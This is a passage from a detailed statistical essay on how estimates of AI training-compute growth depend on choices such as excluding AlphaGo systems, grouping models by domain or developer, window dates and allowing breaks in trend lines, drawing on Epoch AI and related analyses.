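| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.5x | 1.2x | 4.5 years |

Starting the measurement about a year earlier changes the estimate from near-stagnation to growth of roughly 3x to 4x a year. None of these rates is close to OpenAI's 11.5x, so Lyzhov was right that the earlier pace had ended. His stronger suggestion, that the largest runs had almost stopped growing, depends on measuring from AlphaGo Zero.

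The choice of starting model still affects growth estimates that run to recent models. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute grew by about 4.3x a year. If AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute as GPT-3, growth from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 was 2.6x a year.

Datasets differ on whether GPT-3 or AlphaGo Zero used more training compute. Lyzhov's estimates put GPT-3 ahead, but the 2022 dataset puts AlphaGo Zero slightly ahead, so its record there lasts until August 2021. The difference is within the normal error of such estimates. OpenAI, for example, aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. DeepMind's paper also didn't state how many machines generated AlphaGo Zero's practice games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) inferred about 1,600 machines, each with four of Google's TPU chips.

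Estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, varied even more. An earlier calculation gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov thought it was based on a misreading of DeepMind's announcement, and got 2 × 10^23 from DeepMind's later paper. A reader then pointed out that he had confused chips with boards, which hold several chips, and corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the earliest estimate. When so few models are near the record, an error in the estimate for one of them can change whether growth appears to have continued or stopped.

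### Growth rates with and without the two systems

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted trends to record-setting models with and without the AlphaGo systems. The table combines their results with those from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis.

| Fit | Both included | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models, 2016 to 2022 | 2.7x a year (8.5-month doubling) | 3.0x a year (7.5-month doubling) |
| Frontier models, one line from 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 5.3x |
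| Frontier models, recent growth after a change of slope | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Frontier models, recent growth after a jump in level | 4.4x | 4.8x |

With both systems included, the 2022 paper gives the record-setting models a doubling time of 8.5 months in its table but one year in its text. The table is more likely to be right, because its fitted line rises from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in roughly six years, which is about eight doublings, or one every nine months.

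Excluding the two systems also changes which other models count as records. The sample grows from seven models to nine, so removing two record-setters admits four models that had beaten every earlier model except the AlphaGo systems. The 95% interval for the slope narrows from 0.3–1.6 to 0.3–0.6 OOMs a year. With only seven models, some of the random resamples contain few models from after 2017, and a line from the early models up to AlphaGo Zero is very steep. (The paper gives the interval for the doubling time without the two systems as 6.1 to 7.1 months, with a median of 7.6, so its upper end must be a misprint.)

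Sevilla and colleagues used the fit without the two systems to argue that records had grown about as fast after September 2015 as before. In that fit the later doubling time was 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months before 2016. But the intervals are so wide that the 8.5 months estimated with both systems included would also have been consistent with steady growth, so they didn't need to exclude the systems to make this argument.

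The better-known growth rates for frontier models are 3.3x with the two AlphaGo systems and 4.2x without them, but the size of this difference depends on how the analyst models the slowdown around 2018. Both figures come from fitting a line that can change slope but can't jump. The AlphaGo systems date from just before the change in slope, so including them raises the point where the two parts of the line meet. The later part then starts too high and rises more slowly to fit the models that follow. If the line can also jump, the later part can start at the level of the models it describes, and the two rates are closer, at 4.4x and 4.8x.

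Epoch AI compared these fits with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. With both systems included, the fit with a jump scores clearly better than the one with only a bend. Epoch AI's report calls the bend, which gives 3.3x, the best fit in its main text, but this contradicts its footnote and appendix. With both systems excluded, the bend scores slightly better. The best-scoring fit gives 4.4x with the two systems and 4.2x without them. Excluding them therefore changes the estimate of recent growth a lot if the analyst requires a continuous line, but little otherwise.

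### Whether the exclusion is justified

Epoch AI treated the AlphaGo systems as atypical because they were trained to play games through intensive reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data.

A rough calculation can check the second reason. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games played against itself over 40 days, according to *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020). Its successor, AlphaZero, ran about 800 forward passes to explore possible continuations before each move. Learning from the resulting position once takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Even if training had used every position ten times, playing the games would have taken the compute of 800 out of every 830 passes, or 96%.

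Image classifiers and early language models did not need compute to generate their training data, because people had already taken the photographs and written the text. Counting only the compute used to update the network, and assuming training used each position ten times, AlphaGo Zero would fall from about 44 times the pre-2017 record to less than twice that record and would no longer be an extreme outlier.

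The training runs may also have been inefficient. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have been too small for the compute used to train them, since both improved very little late in training. This evidence is weaker because the suggestion rests partly on experiments with much simpler games, and because a small network can evaluate more positions per second, which is an advantage in a timed match.

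These are reasonable grounds for excluding the two systems from a forecast of language model training, but not for calling the trend in the remaining data the trend in frontier compute. DeepMind did assemble the hardware and carry out the runs, and the simulated games helped make the systems work. The purpose of each operation doesn't matter when estimating how much compute developers are willing and able to put into one project. Sevilla and colleagues chose not to filter out high-compute models by default for a similar reason, though they made an exception for these two in their analysis of records.

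The reasons given for excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also apply to other systems. DeepMind trained AlphaZero by self-play, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, learned by reinforcement learning. If simulated experience is the problem, an analyst should check all of these systems, not just the two furthest above the trend line. As with the low-compute outliers, a better fit without the AlphaGo systems isn't independent support for excluding them.

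Cottier and colleagues excluded a broader class of models when they refitted their cost trend without any model trained on Google's chips. They did this because data on the chips' prices were uncertain, a reason readers can judge without knowing which models were above or below the trend line. The paper gives the results both with and without these models.

Some of Epoch AI's other analyses exclude the AlphaGo systems through general rules rather than by name. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* keeps only models that handle language, which excludes the AlphaGo systems, then ranks the remaining models by compute and drops any released before 2020.

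A general rule can still let the AlphaGo systems influence a sample that excludes them. In its analysis of chips and training time, Epoch AI ranked the models first, then dropped those from before 2018. The AlphaGo systems therefore took up two of the ten places when later models were ranked. Until larger models pushed them out, a new model had to beat the eighth-largest of the other models to qualify, not the tenth-largest.

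### Newer models trained with reinforcement learning

Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models, especially those designed to reason through problems. Typically, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If producing training data by simulation was a reason to exclude AlphaGo Zero, it could also be a reason to exclude some models from 2025 and 2026.

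Language models usually spend a much smaller share of their compute on generating data than AlphaZero did. Writing a token takes one forward pass, whereas AlphaZero needed hundreds to choose a move. Learning from that token takes as much compute as about three forward passes. If the model learns once from everything it writes, generating the data takes about a quarter of the compute used for reinforcement learning. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, the share rises to about three quarters. Scoring the answers would take additional compute. Excluding every model trained with reinforcement learning would therefore group together models that spend very different shares of their compute on generating data. A rule based on that share would be more consistent, but outsiders can seldom apply it because developers rarely publish the split.

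Decisions about these models can noticeably change the estimated growth rate because the models come at the end of the series. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Suppose that one model a year from 2020 to 2026 follows the 5x trend exactly, and that half the compute of the last two went to reinforcement learning. Excluding that half lowers the compute counted for each of those two models by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the fitted growth rate falls to 4.4x a year. This change is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, but the exclusion always lowers the estimate.

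Dropping the two models would leave the fitted rate at 5x, but the estimate would then contain no information about 2025 or 2026. An analyst could drop them unintentionally by adopting a rule like the one in Epoch AI's analysis of chips and training time. That analysis excludes any model fine-tuned from a base model, because such models are less informative about trends in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The rule excludes a reasoning model built on an existing base model even if its reinforcement learning used more compute than training the base model did.

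## Grouping models by domain and developer

Leaving out the AlphaGo systems because they play games comes close to treating games as a separate domain. Sevilla and colleagues went further and fitted a separate line to each domain, because models for different tasks have different designs and may not scale in the same way.

### Growth by domain

| Domain, 2009 to 2022 | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Multiple per year |
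|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 | 4.0x |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 | 5.7x |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | Includes no growth | 6.3x |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 | 3.4x |

The intervals for vision and language overlap, so these data don't clearly show that training compute grew faster for language models. The "Other" category pools every domain with fewer than ten models, such as speech, driving and robotics. Its growth rate is hard to interpret because the mix of domains may have changed over the period.

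In 2022, "other" also included multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The same grouping would now exclude GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 from the language category, because Epoch AI labels them both "multimodal" and "language" in its table of notable models, whose newest entry dates from September 2025. The largest model in the table labelled only "language" is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which used about a thirteenth of Grok 4's compute.

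Training compute appears to have grown fastest in games, but the estimate is too uncertain to use, with an interval running from no growth to about 13x a year. Sevilla and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the uncertainty: there were few models, different games may be different domains, and developers may not have advanced game-playing systems as steadily as those in other fields. The group also mixes very large corporate projects with modest ones. In Epoch AI's table, Pluribus, a poker program from July 2019, used 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, while AlphaStar, published three months later, used 1.1 × 10^23, well over a million times as much.

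The data are so scattered that the slope depends on a few early models. A line fitted to the 21 game systems in the table up to the end of 2021 rises 3.9x a year. Without the two earliest, DQN and the poker program SmooCT, it rises 2.0x a year.

The table also has a much lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is nearly 500 times less compute than GPT-3 used, whereas in the 2022 dataset AlphaGo Zero used slightly more than GPT-3. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model in the table when it came out, and there is no reason to exclude it as an outlier.

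### How language models caught up

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 7.4x to 12.2x. This is more than twice the rate for all notable models. Epoch AI started the period with the Transformer's publication because its database had compute estimates for only 21 earlier notable language models.

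Most of the difference comes from language models catching up with the rest of the field in training compute. The medians below come from Epoch AI's table and include multimodal models that handle language.

| Year ending in May | Median notable language model (FLOP) | Largest model of any kind so far (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^21 | 29,000 |
| 2024 | 1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
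| Growth per year | 12x | 4.2x | |

Many of the language models from 2017 and 2018 were small academic projects trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. By 2024 most were commercial products. The median training compute of language models grew about 12x a year because the compute of the largest models grew 4.2x a year and the gap between the median and the largest shrank by a factor of 2.9 a year. Both rates could not have continued for long, because the median language model would have overtaken the largest model of any kind in less than four years.

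Some early language models used a lot of compute, though. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 900 times as much as the Transformer. Starting the series in June 2017 leaves that system out, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Epoch AI also fitted a line to the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date. This compute grew about 10x a year over the whole period, but growth slowed to 5.0x a year after mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. The interval for the later rate is 3.1x to 7.3x, and a fit that also allows a jump in 2020 gives 6.7x. Either rate fits the largest language models better than 9.5x a year. Extending growth of 9.5x a year from GPT-3 would overestimate GPT-4's compute by a factor of 8 and Grok 4's by about 60.

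### The current rate for frontier language models

Epoch AI's most recent estimate, on its trends page updated in November 2026, is that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The estimate is based on the top five models by training compute. Epoch AI also used the five largest language models at publication in its analysis of training times. In an earlier version of that work, it estimated that frontier compute had grown 4.8x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4.1x to 5.6x.

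The agreement with the 2024 estimate is encouraging, although the two samples share many models. The interval is narrower than in 2024, probably because there are more data and the start date is fixed. The 2024 fit estimated both the date of the slowdown and the growth rate after it.

The date on the page may also make the trend look more current than it is. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. If the trend line starts in early 2020, it ends in late 2025. This is consistent with Grok 4, from July 2025, still being the largest training run with a published estimate. The 5x rate is probably weak evidence about the models of 2026.

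### Growth by developer

A few companies train most of the largest models, so Epoch AI also fitted a separate trend line to the models of each of three developers. It kept every model that ranked among its developer's ten largest when released.

| Developer | Period | Multiple per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
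| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Epoch AI concludes that 5x a year might also apply to individual companies. But the intervals are too wide to show that one company is scaling faster than another. Over five years, OpenAI's interval covers anything from a 100-fold increase to a 110,000-fold one. (Meta's interval is a 90% interval in the text of the analysis but an 80% one in its summary table.)

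Ranking models within a company excludes few of them when the company has few models. All 18 OpenAI models from August 2017 to May 2024 in Epoch AI's table of notable models would count as "top models", including Whisper, a speech recogniser that used about 1/600 as much compute as GPT-3.5, which followed two months later.

Meta's faster growth may be another case of catching up. In July 2017, its largest model in the table had used about 120 times less compute than Google's translation system. By April 2024, its largest had used about six times less than Gemini Ultra. Narrowing the gap at that pace requires Meta's compute to grow by an extra factor of about 1.5 a year, which is roughly the ratio between Meta's growth rate and Google DeepMind's.

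The results also depend on which models an analyst credits to each company. Epoch AI's table partly credits OpenAI with a small image classifier from the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. Epoch AI left this model out of OpenAI's series because the paper came out before OpenAI officially started and aimed to demonstrate a technique rather than build a leading model. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice changes the estimate considerably. A line through the 18 OpenAI models rises about 6x a year, and adding the Adam model raises this to more than 9x because it is the earliest and by far the smallest.

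Epoch AI grouped models from Google Brain and DeepMind under Google DeepMind, including those from before the two merged in April 2023, along with models credited to Google Research or simply Google. Without this rule, an analyst would have to decide which earlier line of models Gemini Ultra continues. Compute grew about 9x a year from DeepMind's Gopher, a language model from December 2021, to Gemini Ultra, but about 6x a year from PaLM, which Google Research published four months after Gopher.

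Meta's series likewise includes models published under the Facebook name. Joint projects are hard to assign under any of these rules. For example, a 2018 translation model came from both Facebook AI Research and Google Brain, so it could count towards both Meta and Google.

### OpenAI's flagship GPT models

A company's best-known models may be too few to measure its growth precisely. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, twice the rate for the company as a whole. But the fit used only five models, and the confidence interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. A bootstrap resample of five models typically contains only three or four different ones, so the slope varies widely from one resample to the next.

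A straight line also fits the series badly. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation, but the gaps between generations have grown:

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 8 months | about 700x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 15 months | about 50x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | 4.5x |

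The average of 10.9x a year therefore does not describe any part of the series well. By the last step, growth was close to the 5x a year found for frontier language models overall.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Another 100-fold increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer.

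Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to a change in how OpenAI improved its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare. If this account is right, GPT-5's lower training compute doesn't mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's.

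Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5. Refitting the series with the table's estimates for the five earlier models gives growth of 11.8x a year, close to the published 10.9x.

| Models included | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 11.8x |
| The same, plus GPT-4.5 | 9.1x |
| The same, plus GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, if GPT-5 matched GPT-4.5 | 7.8x |
| The same, plus GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, if GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute | 7.1x |

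Adding two new models lowers the estimated growth rate by at least a third. Even 7.1x a year is misleading as a forecast, because the early models still have the most influence on the slope of the trend. Compute grew by at most 2.6x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The company also decides which models belong to such a series by naming them. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had released it under that name, the new generation would have shown a tenfold increase in compute instead of a much smaller one.

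A company's best models are also not always its largest. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Compute can therefore grow much more slowly across the best-performing models than across the largest ones. Epoch AI expected compute in the flagship series to rise again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but an analyst would need an estimate of its compute before adding it to the series.

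### China and the rest of the world

When comparing countries, Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China, including joint projects with foreign companies. It used its full database from January 2025 rather than only notable models, because Chinese models have historically been less likely to meet the notability criteria. It left out the two AlphaGo systems and separately fine-tuned models.

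The ranking came before the language filter, so it excluded most of the language models that were still catching up before 2020. The final sample had 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

| Method | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit, ten largest models | 2.9x a year | 4.8x a year |
| Best-scoring line, ten largest models | 3.5x a year | 4.3x a year |
| Largest model only | 3.1x a year | 4.2x a year |

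Epoch AI says the trends are not highly sensitive to using the largest model instead of the ten largest. The direction of the difference between the two growth rates stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 0.22 orders of magnitude a year in the published fit to 0.13 for the largest model only, and to 0.09 with the best-scoring lines.

The published growth rates also cover different periods. The Chinese rate applies from October 2021, when the line for Chinese models changes slope, while the rate for other countries comes from a single line fitted to all the models since 2018.

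## Choosing the dates and allowing for breaks

After selecting a set of models, an analyst still has to choose when the trend line starts and ends, and whether its slope can change between those dates. The comparison between China and other countries depended on both choices. Some choices of dates and breaks hardly affect the estimated growth rate, while others can leave it almost undetermined.

### Start and end dates

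Popular accounts often start the deep learning period in 2012, with AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues start it in 2010, because they think little about AlexNet was new. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on graphics chips by 2006, and by 2010 some networks had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Speech recognition researchers had also begun using deep learning before AlexNet won its image contest.

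Starting the trend in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the estimated doubling time of training compute, which goes from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The later start drops only seven of the 98 models. These have a lot of leverage because they are the earliest, but they lie close to the line that fits the rest. The share of variation that the line explains falls from 0.70 to 0.58, mostly because a shorter period contains less growth to explain, so the fall isn't a reason to prefer 2010.

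A short recent window is much less informative. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 4.4x a year between February 2022 and May 2024, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. If models are spread evenly over a window, the standard error of the slope (its typical error from chance) is roughly

standard error = 3.5 × scatter / (years × √models)

The training compute of notable models scatters around its trend by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. With 100 models over those two and a quarter years, the formula gives a 90% interval from 1.5x to about 12.6x, close to the published one. Halving the window makes the interval nearly three times as wide, because the data then cover less time and include fewer models. At the same rate of about 45 models a year, an analyst would need more than six years of data to distinguish growth of 4x a year from 5x.

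The end date matters too, even over long periods. Epoch AI checked what it would have found if it had stopped in June 2020:

| Sample, starting in 2010 | Ending June 2020 | Ending May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 3.2x a year (2.7x to 3.8x) | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
| Top 10 at release | 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x) | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) |

Adding four years of data raised one estimated growth rate and lowered the other, so a single straight line may fit at least one of the samples poorly.

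### Four possible shapes

Epoch AI fitted four curves to the logarithm of compute:

- A single exponential is the usual straight line, a + b·t.
- A kink lets the slope change from b to b + d at some date, but the two parts of the line have to meet there.
- A discontinuity lets the slope change and also lets the line jump up or down at that date.
- Hyperbolic growth speeds up continuously. Its usual formula is a − k·log10(D − t), which goes to infinity at date D. Compute obviously can't do that, but the curve can still describe accelerating growth over a limited period.

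To fit a kink or a discontinuity, the analyst also has to find the date of the break. Epoch AI compared the possible dates and kept the one with the best score, excluding any date with fewer than ten models before or after it. Without a minimum, the program could put the break just before the last two or three models and fit a nearly perfect line through them.

Ten models can still be too few to estimate a growth rate. When Epoch AI fitted a kink to resamples of all notable models, the interval for the recent growth rate ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. The interval for the break date reached October 2023, seven months before the data ended. Ten scattered models from seven months can produce almost any slope. Resamples also repeat some models, so the ten data points may come from fewer than ten models.

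More flexible curves always fit the existing data at least as well, so Epoch AI compared them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity. Apart from a constant, it is

BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + p × ln(n)

where n is the number of models and p is the number of fitted parameters. Lower scores are better. In a sample of 333 models, each extra parameter costs 5.8 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that.

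Epoch AI also used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the models into ten parts, fitting the curve to nine, measuring its errors on the tenth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. A curve that follows noise in the data will usually do badly on models it wasn't fitted to.

### The result depends on the sample

The table compares each shape with a single exponential. A negative BIC difference favours the more complex shape. The top-10 results exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

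| Shape | Notable: BIC difference | Notable: resamples preferring it | Notable: cross-validation error | Top 10: BIC difference | Top 10: resamples preferring it | Top 10: cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 0 | n/a | 3.27 | 0 | n/a | 0.53 |
| Kink | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | −20.9 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Discontinuity | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | −19.2 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | +39.1 | 0% | 0.76 |

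For notable models, no growth curve fits clearly better than a single exponential, but Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration. A hyperbolic curve has a slightly lower cross-validation error, and in the best-fitting curve with a kink, compute grows faster after 2018, at about 5.5x a year.

The BIC comparison between the kink and the single exponential also depends on how parameters are counted. Epoch AI's published significance tests imply that it counted three extra parameters for the kink and four for the discontinuity, in each case one more than the equations need. With one fewer, the kink would be only 0.4 BIC points behind the single exponential. But the higher count is defensible, because searching many dates for the best break gives a curve more freedom than an ordinary parameter does.

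The resampling percentages probably overstate the case for a break. In the original data on notable models, the discontinuity scores 9.5 points worse than the single exponential, which is outside the resampling interval of −13.1 to +9.0. The resamples tend to favour breaks more than the original data do, likely because repeated models in the resamples form artificial clusters that a flexible line can fit.

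For the top 10, the evidence for a break doesn't depend on those percentages. If the models were independent, a BIC difference of 20.9 would correspond to odds of roughly 35,000 to 1 in favour of the kink. But each model's place in the top 10 depends on the models before it, and developers often build on their own earlier work. The true odds must therefore be lower, though they could be much lower and still favour the kink. A discontinuity also beats a single exponential for every N from 5 to 20 that Epoch AI reports, with the AlphaGo systems included.

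Cross-validation gives weaker support for a break. Adding a kink reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding a discontinuity slightly increases it. Epoch AI kept the single exponential in a similar case, Google DeepMind's models, where BIC strongly favoured a discontinuity but cross-validation did not.

The best estimate for the date of the kink is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table. Estimated growth after the kink is 4.2x a year, or 3.3x with the two AlphaGo systems included. If the fit also allows the line to jump, the interval for the date widens to September 2014 to June 2020. The data therefore support a slowdown in the top 10 much more strongly than any particular date for it.

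### Why only the top 10 shows a clear break

A change in slope is easier to see in the top 10 because they are less scattered. They typically lie about 0.7 OOMs from their line, compared with 1.8 for all notable models. If 333 models with the larger scatter were spread evenly over the period, the slope would have to change by about 0.4 OOMs a year halfway through (for example, from 2.5x to 6.3x a year) for a kinked line to have a better BIC than a straight one. With the smaller scatter, a change of less than 0.3 OOMs a year would be enough, even with only 100 models.

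Changes in different parts of the field can also cancel out. Suppose a quarter of the models are at the frontier, where growth slows in 2018 from 0.9 to 0.6 OOMs a year (7.9x to 4x), while growth among the rest speeds up from 0.5 to 0.6 (3.2x to 4x). The average over all the models rises by 0.6 OOMs a year both before and after 2018, so the full sample has no break. Something like this probably happened, since language models were catching up with the frontier until about 2020.

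The rank rule doesn't seem to have created the break. The growing number of models makes the top-10 line steeper, but if that number grew steadily, it added about 0.08 orders of magnitude a year to the slope both before and after 2018.

Newer data suggest a similar slowdown. The table shows the training compute of the tenth-largest model as of each date, using Epoch AI's estimates for notable models from 2010 to September 2025. The estimates include the revised, much lower figures for the AlphaGo systems.

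| Period | Tenth-largest at the start (FLOP) | Tenth-largest at the end (FLOP) | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 to end of 2017 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 6.7x |
| End of 2017 to end of 2022 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 4.4x |
| End of 2022 to September 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.4x |

This is only a rough check, because the first figure depends on a handful of small early models.

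### Lohn's earlier finding

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already found a slowdown among the largest models in *Scaling AI* (2023). He kept the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight line with a kinked one. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and on the scale he used, a difference of 5 to 10 is already strong evidence.

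Lohn's rule is much looser than Epoch AI's phrase "within 10%" suggests, since it admits models a full OOM below the record.

A single outlier can still change the sample a lot. If AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a later model needed 3 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify, and only four models from between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 in Epoch AI's current table reach that level. If AlphaGo Zero used 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the revised estimate, sixteen would qualify. Epoch AI's top-10 rule is much less sensitive to such a revision.

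Lohn doesn't give the year of the kink in his text. Epoch AI puts it at around 2017, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and then slower growth at the start of the 2020s. The two analyses agree fairly well on the timing, but they aren't independent, because Lohn used Epoch AI's data.

Lohn also thought compute might be growing more smoothly across all models than at the frontier, but he said this would be hard to test without a dataset that represents all models. Epoch AI's notable models fit his suggestion, but they are a selected group too.

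### What might have caused the slowdown

Epoch AI suggests that from 2010 to 2018 developers ran experiments that were small relative to the compute available. Once they saw that bigger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small clusters of chips. Going much beyond 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it.

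The timing fits reasonably well. In Epoch AI's current table, the largest training run was 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016 and only 8.7 × 10^21 three years later. Then, in May 2020, GPT-3 used about 36 times as much. We wouldn't quite expect a pause followed by a jump if larger clusters had simply slowed steady growth.

The threshold of 10^22 FLOP also seems low. At the speed and 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for Image GPT, about 50 of Nvidia's V100 chips could do that much computation in two months. Older chips would have taken far longer, but 50 chips is not a large cluster. At least once the V100 was available, developers' willingness to pay for bigger runs may have limited growth more than hardware did.

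Lohn put more weight on money, arguing that each further improvement in performance costs much more than the last and that companies seemed reluctant to keep increasing their spending. This may explain why growth slowed from its early pace, but spending didn't stall after he wrote. The compute of the largest known run grew about 3.9x a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025.

### Has growth changed again?

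The newest estimates don't show whether growth in training compute has recently sped up or slowed down, because Epoch AI gives only one rate, 5x a year, for the top five language models over the whole period since 2020.

For all notable models from 2010 to September 2025, Epoch AI gives growth of 4.4x a year in its headline but 4.7x in its results table, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x. Both figures are higher than the 4.1x it found for the period to May 2024. The intervals overlap and Epoch AI has changed which models it counts as notable, so the difference may not reflect an acceleration.

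In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI says instead that training compute scaling "has slowed". This describes leading models released since GPT-4, not a line fitted to the largest training runs. Epoch AI expects growth to return to trend, "though perhaps not for long".

Growth estimates from short windows can easily mislead. The training compute of the tenth-largest model grew 4.7x during 2023 and 7.8x during 2024, but only 1.4x in the first eight months of 2025. An analyst could have reported an acceleration at the end of 2024 and a sharp slowdown less than a year later. Part of the apparent slowdown may come from closed models with no compute estimate. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov claimed a "severe slowdown" based on a similarly short period of about three years.

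Chip sales provide more recent data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 leading sales. The chips also run finished models and smaller experiments, so slower growth in sales needn't mean slower growth in the largest training runs.

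A developer's largest training runs can grow faster than its stock of chips if it devotes a larger share of the chips to them. Using spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI forecast that this would allow growth of 5x a year for another one or two years. It expected a slowdown after that because larger clusters take longer to build. It estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model, so investors wait longer to judge the returns.

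Frontier developers can also raise the share of the world's AI chips they use. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but that this could become harder within a few years as their share grows. Their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production.

Longer training runs have been another source of compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has risen 1.4x a year since 2020, and that it would reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that probably wouldn't make economic sense. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. With the scatter and number of notable models assumed above, an analyst would need about five years of data after the change to distinguish the new rate from the old one.

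## Testing a growth rate and reporting it

An analyst can test how much a growth rate depends on the choices behind it without waiting five years for more data, but each of the usual tests covers only some of those choices.

### What the usual tests can detect

A bootstrap interval covers only chance variation among the models that passed the selection rules. To include uncertainty about selection, the analyst would have to take each resample, randomly vary each compute estimate within its error range, rank or filter the models again, search again for any break, and refit the line.

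The ordinary bootstrap also treats models as independent, although models from one developer often share a budget and a computing cluster. With a sample of 100 models, a resample omits any given model about 37% of the time, but it omits all five models from one developer less than 1% of the time. If those five models raise the end of the fitted line, the interval will hardly reflect the trend without them. Resampling whole developers instead of single models mostly solves this problem if the sample has enough developers.

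A threshold sweep changes one rule and holds the others fixed. Varying the rank cut-off barely changed Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate, but switching to the old z-score rule lowered it from 5.3x to 3.7x a year. A sweep's result can also depend on the settings held fixed. Removing the two AlphaGo systems barely changes a single straight line fitted from 2010, so an analyst who tested the exclusion only on that line would wrongly conclude that it barely affects estimates of recent growth.

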